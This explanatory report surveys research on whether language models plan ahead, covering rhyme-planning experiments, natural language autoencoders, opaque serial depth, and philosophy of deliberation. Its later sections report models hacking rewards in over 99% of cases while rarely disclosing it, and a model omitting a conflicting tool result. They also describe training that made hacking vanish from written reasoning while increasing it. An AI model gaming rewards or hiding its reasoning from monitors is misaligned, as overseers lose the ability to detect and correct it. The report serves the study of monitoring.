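They then took the second lines that the models had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and steered the models towards the new rhyme again. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have found it more easily when completing those lines, but they were about equally successful with both sets. Steering had changed the wording of the lines, but not in a way that clearly helped the models reach the new rhyme.

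Differences between the two tests may explain the results. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, so the steering could impose the new rhyme on either line and hide a small difference between them. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a little preparation in the second line. They checked only whether the rhyme was more likely than chance, which is a lower standard.

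Both teams also found that the rhyme has most of its influence late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry the rhyme information forward. In four examples, patching those heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering, and the heads mattered mostly near the end of the second line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that seem to plan a short phrase, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they injected such features into children's stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. The models may therefore prepare the last few words of a line without planning all of it.

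Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can decode from a model with what the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than a probe at the first word of the second line.

They also checked whether probes can predict distant words in ordinary text. Predictions grew worse with distance, and eight tokens ahead they were no better than guessing from how common each word is. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes predicted it far better. The models therefore carry information about the coming rhyme that they don't carry about distant words in general.

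The researchers then used patching to see whether the models used this information. They recorded a model's activations on a line ending in "fear" and inserted them while it was completing the same line ending in "fright". They counted how often the model rhymed with "fear" instead. These are the results when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
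|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, but changing those activations hardly ever changed the rhyme. Both models kept using the information at the last word before it. In Gemma-3-27B, the information that mattered moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the activations at the line break in a single layer changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time.

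Five attention heads carry most of this information in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui ran the model with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded what the five heads passed to the line break. Inserting just those outputs into an unaltered run changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break (63%). Patching the five heads one at a time had no measurable effect, and random sets of heads had no effect.

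These percentages come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 attempts each. The 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the inserted information might affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use such information from the line break. Gemma-3-27B was the only model they tested that showed the effect. They did not test Gemma2 9B, in which Maar and colleagues had found a similar effect.

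### A plan or a remembered constraint

All three studies agree that intervening at the end of the first line can change a rhyme several words later, but they differ on whether this shows planning.

Changing the activations at "fright" is much like replacing the word "fright" in the prompt. Suppose a model writes its second line without selecting a rhyme in advance, and works out the rhyme from the earlier text only when it reaches the last word. If researchers have replaced "fright" with "fear", the model will rhyme with "fear", so steering at "fright" would succeed even though the model planned nothing. Successful steering shows that the model retains a constraint and applies it later. This fits Maar and colleagues' definition of a planning representation, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has already chosen a word.

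An effect at the line break is more informative. A line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere, and the model put it there before writing the second line. But that information could still be a copy of the rhyme constraint. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't show that the model had chosen a particular word.

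The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku better distinguishes planning a specific word from only remembering the rhyme constraint. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to end the line with "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". The constraint stayed the same, but the final word and the words leading up to it changed. A remembered constraint alone would not explain either change.

Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Remembering a rhyme and using it later is common, even in fairly small models. Many models probably also prepare the last few words before the rhyme to fit it, though the two tests give different results on how much. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word and writes a whole line to lead up to it comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the team found planned words in only about half of the poems.

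Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason planning is rare. During next-token training, the model always continues from human text, never from its own mistakes. If it fails to predict "an", the training text still contains "an", so the model predicts "accountant" from a correct sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from text it has written itself, so it may gain more from planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models with further training to follow instructions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the cause.

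### Translating activations into sentences

These experiments test for a word or rhyme that the researchers already have in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't require a guess in advance. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector from the model under study and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the error:

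error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original vector, V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and the reconstructor R turns that description back into a vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to h.

The team reports the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable English, the team first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

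The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 and the carrot poem. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and also "habit". They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers used the difference between them to steer the model at the line break. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other lines were odd or broken.

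The result is evidence of forward planning, but weaker evidence of backward planning. One edited line, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", still compares hunger to an animal, as the original did, so it needed little preparation for the new word. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the steering overrode the rhyme instead of leading the model to another suitable word.

The vector might also just promote the word "mouse", since that word was in the edited description. The team addressed this in another experiment, where they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When they edited the description from "reward" to "penalty" and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the effect can't come from promoting a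 word in the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice but question whether it amounts to a belief about rewards. The vector may act like an extra instruction in the prompt, and a representation of the task or a leaning towards one kind of answer would respond to that in the same way as a belief.

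### How to check a description

A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. In the summer of 2026, researchers in the MATS programme tested a related worry in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, starting one from honest summaries written by Claude and the other from deliberately false ones, also by Claude. The two explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68. Yet only 7.6% of the claims about the text were accurate for the autoencoder started from honest summaries, and 0.7% for the one started from false summaries.

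One likely reason is that the false summaries still tended to quote the last token correctly, and this quote contributes more to the reconstruction than any other part of the description. Errors elsewhere have little effect. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, although it explained less of the variance. Its claims about a text's theme were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details.

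Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to single details. They found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more often true. On average, deleting a true claim also damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. These checks rest on claims about the input text, which a reader can verify, and may not work for claims about what the model is planning.

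Another interpretability method can test such a claim. In one case, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate trace of the model's features supported this, because those for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the question.

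*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim in a description is true of the activation and based on it. A description can pass this test without showing how the model later uses the information. At a line break in Qwen3-32B, for example, a correct statement about the coming rhyme would describe information that the model hardly uses there.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions of Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones in a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing this from the start made them vague.

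They also had the model answer mathematics problems with only a number, and checked whether the description just before the answer named a plausible method. Scores rose early in training and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the vector, and information about the model's working may help less with that than information about the text it has just read.

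Another test measured whether the autoencoder's output showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers had established the cause by removing the hint and running the model again. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite earlier work in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An observer still has to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

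## Written reasoning and the computation it leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An observer can read this *chain of thought* without a probe or an autoencoder, so it is the easiest place to see what a model is considering. The model also uses this text to reach its answer. But it does a great deal of computation between tokens, and it does not have to write down everything that affects the result.

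### How writing adds computation

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, from its first layer to its last. Each layer can use activations from earlier positions, but only those produced by the layers below it. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it down as tokens, which become part of the input to later passes. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers runs about 1,000 passes in sequence, and each can build on the tokens already written.

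A model can work out whether the digit 7 appears an odd or even number of times in the sequence 7, 2, 7, 7, 5 by writing a running count after each digit: 1, 1, 2, 3, 3. Each count depends only on the previous count and the next digit, so each pass through the model requires little computation, and the last count gives the answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models did little better than guessing on this task, called Parity, when they had to answer immediately.

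A written token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries only about 17 bits of information, while the activations at a single position contain thousands of numbers. Later passes can read many of those numbers as well as the token, so a model can carry information forward without putting it into words.

### How a chain of thought resembles a search

At the junction, a model might write that the left road leads to exits worth 5 and 0, that the right road leads to 3 either way, and that left is therefore better. If the 5 in its prompt becomes a 1, the model can compare the new numbers and switch to the right road without any change to its parameters. On harder problems, models write out one approach, flag a mistake, then go back and try another. A reader sees options, predicted results and a choice, much as in the record of a search.

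A search program generates possible futures with a world model and compares them using a fixed rule, whereas in a chain of thought a single network proposes the options, predicts their results, evaluates them and determines when to stop, all by choosing the next token. The network may describe a chess position that the rules don't allow, or omit the reply that refutes its plan. It may also write that turning right is better and then turn left, because no separate code selects the option it rated highest. Tools remove some of these differences, since a model can run a simulator or a program instead of predicting the result.

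Some systems come closer to a search by sampling many chains for the same question and selecting one answer. If each chain independently has a 40% chance of being right, eight chains have a 98% chance of including at least one right answer. In a programming task, the system can run tests on the answers and keep one that passes. Without a test, it can take the most common answer, which works well if the wrong chains disagree. If the wrong chains all make the same mistake, they produce 60% of the answers on average, and sampling more chains makes the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

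A system can also use the model's confidence to judge a chain of reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that confidence at a few positions is more informative than the average over the whole text, because most tokens are easy to predict whether or not the reasoning is sound. For Qwen3-32B, using only the most uncertain positions raised the chance that a correct chain would outscore an incorrect one from 72% to 78%.

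### Measuring the computation between tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring a model's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation it can do without an intermediate step that people can read.

To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so they count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps: two pairs first, then the two results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The depth is then:

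depth = minimum, over circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

The definition excludes circuits vastly larger than the network. Otherwise a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow.

One of the paper's examples is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

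| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. This is an upper bound, because someone might find a shallower circuit that computes the same thing.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound depends on the length of the text, T:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

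At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, each depending on the one before, the whole computation can be almost 12 million steps deep, but its opaque depth is still at most 11,662 because the count starts again at every readable token.

The measure gives an upper limit on a model's unread computation but doesn't show how much the model uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a readable token is only a snapshot of the computation. A model could write "try the left exit first" after thousands of steps that nobody can follow, and those words would not explain the steps.

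### Whether a shallow network can plan

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. They rely on a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, the standard model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. Finding the best policy for such a process is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If shallow circuits of reasonable size could solve it, they could solve every other polynomial-time problem too.

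Complexity theorists expect that a shallow circuit can't always match a deep one, even if it is much wider. This conjecture, written P ≠ NC, hasn't been proved. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026) still treats this limit as something theorists believe.

Even if the conjecture is true, the argument does not apply to all planning. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that planning is easy to do in parallel when the result of every action is certain. Suppose a map has 1,000 junctions. A circuit can find the best two-move route between every pair of junctions at once, join these into the best four-move routes, and so on, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 moves. Each round takes one step for addition and ten to compare up to 1,000 midpoints, so the whole calculation is about 110 steps deep, although it needs some ten billion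 additions. This shortcut fails when results are random, because the best action at one stage depends on values for the next stage that the circuit has not yet calculated.

The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with problem size, but it doesn't give the largest problem that a circuit of depth 11,662 can handle. The Sokoban network revises its routes with nine layers of computation per move, and Leela's 15-layer network uses information about moves several turns ahead. Limited depth is therefore a good reason to expect that very long planning has to go through the text, but it is only weak evidence that a single pass involves no planning.

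### Designs that keep reasoning out of the text

The limit on opaque depth comes from the standard transformer's design, and other designs loosen it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues work through several:

| Design | How unread results move on | Longest unread computation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer | Through the same layers repeatedly | One loop × the number of loops |
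| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | Grows with layers plus tokens |
| Latent chain of thought | From the last layer back to the first, as activations | One pass × the number of latent steps |
| Memory made of activations | From one task to the next | No fixed limit |

In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If Gemma 3 27B did this for 1,000 steps, the bound on its opaque depth would rise from 11,662 to almost 12 million. The model would have the extra computation that written reasoning provides, but an observer would have no text to read.

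Opaque depth depends on what counts as readable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated passes. Between passes, it also carries forward a vector for each position, which people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's opaque depth at up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. That figure is for the maximum of 48 passes, but the model usually needs 12 to 16.

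The team then reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens, or to those with a probability of at least 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Under the 3% rule, the remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text. If these intermediate states count as readable, the depth falls to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

DiffusionGemma can still revise a word during these passes, and later words can influence earlier ones, but none of this appears in the finished text. Even so, monitors could extract about as much information from its reasoning as from Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other designs, or after extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only results.

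### Redwood's version and the dispute over Astra

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever does the measuring decide what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training begins. Under this rule, a model's output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand. The developer must not then add outputs that lack a meaning people understand, or change the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data.

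This makes the measure easy to apply, but a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Redwood's researchers accept this and recommend testing separately how well people can monitor the text.

For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S tokens, their measure is roughly:

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The formula rounds each logarithm up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If it runs all its layers twice for every token, the depth doubles to 10,320. By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Google's figures follow different counting rules, so they aren't directly comparable with these. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition, which counts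 a long series of operations that involve very little computation.

Depth became a public issue in September 2026, when *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers. On 2 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied in a post that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to a Chinese translation of the post in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he also considered the monitoring of written reasoning fragile and thought it was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

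The comparison with GPT-4 is consistent with a large increase in depth over more recent models. If Astra's predecessors had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's, Astra is three times as deep as they were. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase is possible. They add that OpenAI's system card reports substantially lower monitorability for Astra than for earlier models, and that the cause is unclear.

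Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was unsure whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor. The larger worry, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, was that many more loops would make it impossible to monitor a model through its chain of thought. In Redwood's formula, depth is proportional to the number of loops, so a developer could increase depth much faster by adding loops than by building larger models, the usual method.

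### What models can do without written steps

Depth is a property of a model's design, so researchers also need to test what trained models can do without writing out their reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' tests, immediate answers were close to random on the Cycle task, as they were on Parity. In Cycle, the model gets a list of one-way links that form either one ring or two and has to decide whether two points are on the same ring. Written reasoning generally helped substantially on the team's other tasks too.

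Xu and colleagues used early signals in Qwen3-32B's activations to identify easy questions for which the model could skip its reasoning. It skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of the questions in a test of common sense and 12.4% in a test of general knowledge, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

A broader measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On largely software-based tasks from the evaluator METR, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. These models may reason in text, so the trend combines any improvement in single passes with longer or better chains of reasoning and better use of tools, and it can't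 show how fast unwritten computation is growing.

To isolate the computation that a model does not write down, researchers have to prevent it from writing its reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons for frontier models under this condition. These horizons are comparable with METR's only if the tasks are alike, since ten minutes of arithmetic and ten minutes of debugging make different demands.

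### When the answer takes shape

Models can represent a rhyme several words before they write it, so they might also settle on an answer before they write the reasoning for it. The written reasoning would then justify the answer rather than produce it.

Xu and colleagues used probes to look for early answers. At each token in a chain, they tried to predict from the activations the final answer, the next tokens and how long the reasoning would run. They used 12 kinds of task, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems each. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks. The smaller model's chains were about a tenth as long.

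On Parity, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On Cycle, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or ring. In these tasks, the model seems to work out the answer in the text. An observer who reads a running count sees an intermediate result that the model's answer depends on.

On easier questions, the probe predicted the answer better than chance within the first few tokens. It was less accurate than the model's own immediate answers, so Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough gist rather than a plan. The probe's prediction also settled only near the end of the chain. Predictions of upcoming tokens got worse the further ahead they were, and predictions of the reasoning's length were unreliable on most tasks.

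A probe can miss information encoded in a form it can't detect, so the results don't prove that models never settle on an answer to a hard question early. They also don't show that the early gist influences the final answer on easy questions. But they suggest that the written reasoning is most likely to reflect the computation behind the answer when the problem is too hard to solve in one pass.

### Causes that the text omits

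A model's written reasoning can contain every step of a valid argument and still omit the reason the model gave its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

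The same team trained models in environments where they could earn a reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat in over 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned the cheat in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These tests are an unfavorable case for the chain of thought because the model doesn't need it to use the hint. Adopting a suggested answer takes so little computation that it can easily happen within a forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two other studies that used tasks a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning. In both, models struggled when they also had to hide what they were doing from a monitor. A chain of thought is therefore more trustworthy as a record of long calculations than as a list of everything that influenced the answer.

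Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that this could change with training. In principle, a transformer can hide information undetectably in ordinary-looking text. Some models already have unusual control over what they write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all newer models on a benchmark of control over written reasoning. This ability would make it easier for a model to hide information, but it doesn't show that any model does so.

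### What happened when training penalised the text

Developers sometimes see a model plan to cheat in its chain of thought, and they could penalise it for writing such plans. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally reached the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

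Cheng quotes results showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure measures a fall in the use of certain words, and it overstates how far disclosure fell. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and left out 11. By the end, it mentioned 80 and left out 46. On that assumption, disclosed hacks fell by only about a tenth, while undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

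In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related text stayed about the same. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change, but the evidence is one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

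Penalising only a model's final output may still make its written reasoning less informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in simple environments where researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. The same network produces both texts, so training on one can change the other.

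### Monitoring with an incomplete text

Incomplete written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a test on programming tasks during the training of a frontier reasoning model. Another model, GPT-4o, looked for reward hacking and did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Engels and colleagues cite two further studies in which monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than those without it.

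This is compatible with the results on hints, because a monitor only has to find a sign of trouble in some of the bad cases, which is easier than explaining each answer. Suppose a model fails to mention 36.4% of its hacks, as at the end of Google's run. If these omissions were independent, the chance that it would mention none of ten hacks would be about 1 in 24,000, so a monitor that could recognise every mention would almost certainly notice the habit. But someone who wanted to know why the model gave a particular answer would have no explanation for more than a third of the hacks.

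However, omissions are probably not independent of each other. One kind of shortcut may appear in a model's written reasoning nearly every time the model uses it, and another kind hardly ever, in which case reading more text won't reveal the second kind. A monitor's success on known kinds of misbehaviour is therefore only weak evidence that it will catch untested kinds.

To test a single answer, an observer can also edit the model's written reasoning and let it continue. In the Parity example, the observer could change the last running count from 3 to 2. If the model then answers "even", its answer depended on the written count. If it still answers "odd", it may have recounted the digits or carried the right number forward in its activations. Like activation patching, the edit tests whether the answer depends on one piece of information. It can't reveal an influence that the model never wrote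 down, such as a hint in the prompt.

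## Whether a trained policy deliberates

To deliberate, in the ordinary sense, is to think about what to do before doing it. Whether a trained policy does this depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on what counts as deliberation, which philosophers have long disagreed about. Psychologists take a more practical approach. They change what an outcome is worth to an animal and see whether it still performs the action that used to bring that outcome.

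### Three senses of "considering"

The statement that a system "considered" an option can mean any of three things:

- *Representation*: the system contains information about the option.
- *Evaluation*: the system works out what would follow from the option and how good that would be.
- *Dependence*: the system would have chosen differently if the evaluation had come out differently.

Representing an option is a weak condition for considering it. A chess policy network outputs a probability for every legal move, so by that standard it considers all of them, including those that give away its queen.

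A system can also evaluate an option without acting on the result. A driver may work out that a new road is quicker and still take the old one out of habit.

A choice that depends on information about an outcome is easy to mistake for one that depends on an evaluation of that outcome. A driver who avoids a road whenever a police car is parked there may never have thought about a fine. Similarly, activation patching can show that a chess network's move depends on information about a later move, but the network might use that information only as a cue. To show that a choice depends on an evaluation, researchers have to change how good the outcome is, keep everything else the same and see whether the choice changes.

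*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* sets three similar conditions for planning and compares them to how neuroscientists understand planning. Deliberation usually means something more demanding, since people deliberate between options. A strict definition would require representation, evaluation and dependence for at least two options.

### Comparing options at the moment of choice

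On one view, deliberation has to happen when the decision comes up, so a system that only produces a stored answer doesn't deliberate, however good the answer is.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this view for language models in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They start from the fact that a model takes constant time to produce each token. Suppose someone asks a model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A search for a proof will eventually find one if the theorem follows, but may never end if it doesn't, so no procedure can settle every such question within a fixed time. The model answers just as quickly in either case. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that it can't be reasoning in a principled way, and suggest that it retrieves approximate plans from what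 it learned in training.

They also tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and on a version that disguised the names of the actions and objects. A planning program does equally well on both. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 ordinary puzzles and none of the 600 disguised ones. These scores are from 2024 and don't describe current models, but the method is still useful. If an answer depends on what the actions do, new names should make little difference. The test isn't conclusive, because misleading names would probably confuse people too.

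The argument from constant time shows that a fixed budget limits how much a system can deliberate, but not that the system can't deliberate at all. AlphaZero, with 800 simulations per move, also does about the same amount of work for every decision and can't solve every position, yet it plainly compares moves. So does a person who has ten seconds to choose. Maar and colleagues similarly reply that language models could plan in a simpler, heuristic way. People also have limited planning abilities, and they still plan ahead when they speak.

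A model that writes out its reasoning can also spend more computation on a harder question. Kambhampati and colleagues respond in a footnote that a chain of thought changes the original prompt. It does, but if the model wrote the added text, the model made the change itself, just as a person doing long division on paper adds to what is on the page.

They also had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour, then criticise its own answers and try again. The self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. The final answer still depended on an evaluation, though a bad one, so a system can meet all three conditions and deliberate badly.

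Kambhampati and colleagues recommend a loop in which a language model proposes plans and separate programs check them until a plan passes. The combined system evaluates plans even if the language model doesn't. Whether there is deliberation can therefore depend on whether we mean the network or the program that runs it, as with AlphaZero's network and its search.

### Computation, wherever it happens

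On a second view, the comparison can count as deliberation whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it, and whether or not anyone can see it. The Sokoban agent's competing routes would then count just as the branches of a search tree do, if they serve the same function.

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives some support to this view. Ryle points out that a boy who does arithmetic aloud or on paper is reasoning just as much as one who does it silently. Something done silently isn't necessarily thinking, since people can also babble or repeat jingles in their heads. By the same reasoning, neither a model's hidden activations nor its written text is thinking merely because of where it occurs.

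It is hard to say what "the same work" means. Any network that scores several actions and picks the highest-scoring one could be described as comparing them. Requiring evaluation and dependence rules out a network whose scores rest only on surface cues, but some cases remain doubtful. The Sokoban agent gives up routes that run into walls, yet researchers found nothing in its network that represents a route's length. The agent seems to evaluate whether a route is possible, but it is much less clear that it evaluates how good the route is.

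### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Both of these views leave open whether an intelligent choice needs deliberation at all. Ryle argued that it often doesn't. He was attacking the idea that to act intelligently is to do two things, first consider the right rule and then follow it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier act of considering guided it.
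2. Considering is itself something that people do well or badly. Someone may think of the wrong rule, or apply the right one clumsily.
3. Intelligent considering would therefore need an earlier act of considering how to consider, and so on without end.

Nobody could ever finish the series, so some intelligent acts must take place without prior deliberation.

AlphaZero avoids an endless series of searches by using a fixed formula to choose which move to examine next. The priors in that formula come from one pass of the network. If the program had to search to decide where to search, it would never begin. Every search therefore depends on many small choices made without further search.

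Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by reciting the rules. Later he follows them without thinking of them and may even forget how to state them. Another boy learns only by watching which moves other players accept. Ryle holds that both know the rules, because they make permitted moves, avoid forbidden ones and object when an opponent breaks a rule. The second boy learns in roughly the same way as a policy network.

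But Ryle did not think that every well-trained response was intelligent. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, and he called neither intelligent. He separated habits, which people acquire by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they acquire by training. Each performance of a habit copies the one before, whereas a person using an intelligent capacity is, in Ryle's words, "still learning". A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, for example, tests each step, repeats what works and drops what doesn't.

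By Ryle's standard, most policies are habits after deployment, because their parameters no longer change. AlphaZero's network doesn't change between games either, even though the program searches afresh at every move. A language model is closer to the mountaineer within one conversation, because the text records its earlier attempts and affects the next. Ryle's distinction between habit and intelligence therefore does not match the distinction between policy and search.

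The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made a related argument in 2012 and again in their book *In Praise of Desire*. They say that acting for a reason can't always involve deliberation, because deliberation is itself an action and would need deliberation of its own. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants the argument some merit but calls it "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are hard to establish and opponents have several defences. An opponent might say, for example, that people don't deliberate for reasons in the same sense that they act for reasons.

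Even if the regress argument succeeds, it would show only that an agent can act for a reason without deliberating, not that a trained policy acts for reasons. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, acting for a reason means acting on an intrinsic desire, and they identify desire with the working of the brain's reward system. A policy trained on rewards is hard to classify under this theory because rewards shaped its parameters, but the deployed network usually receives none.

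### A machine that looks up its answers

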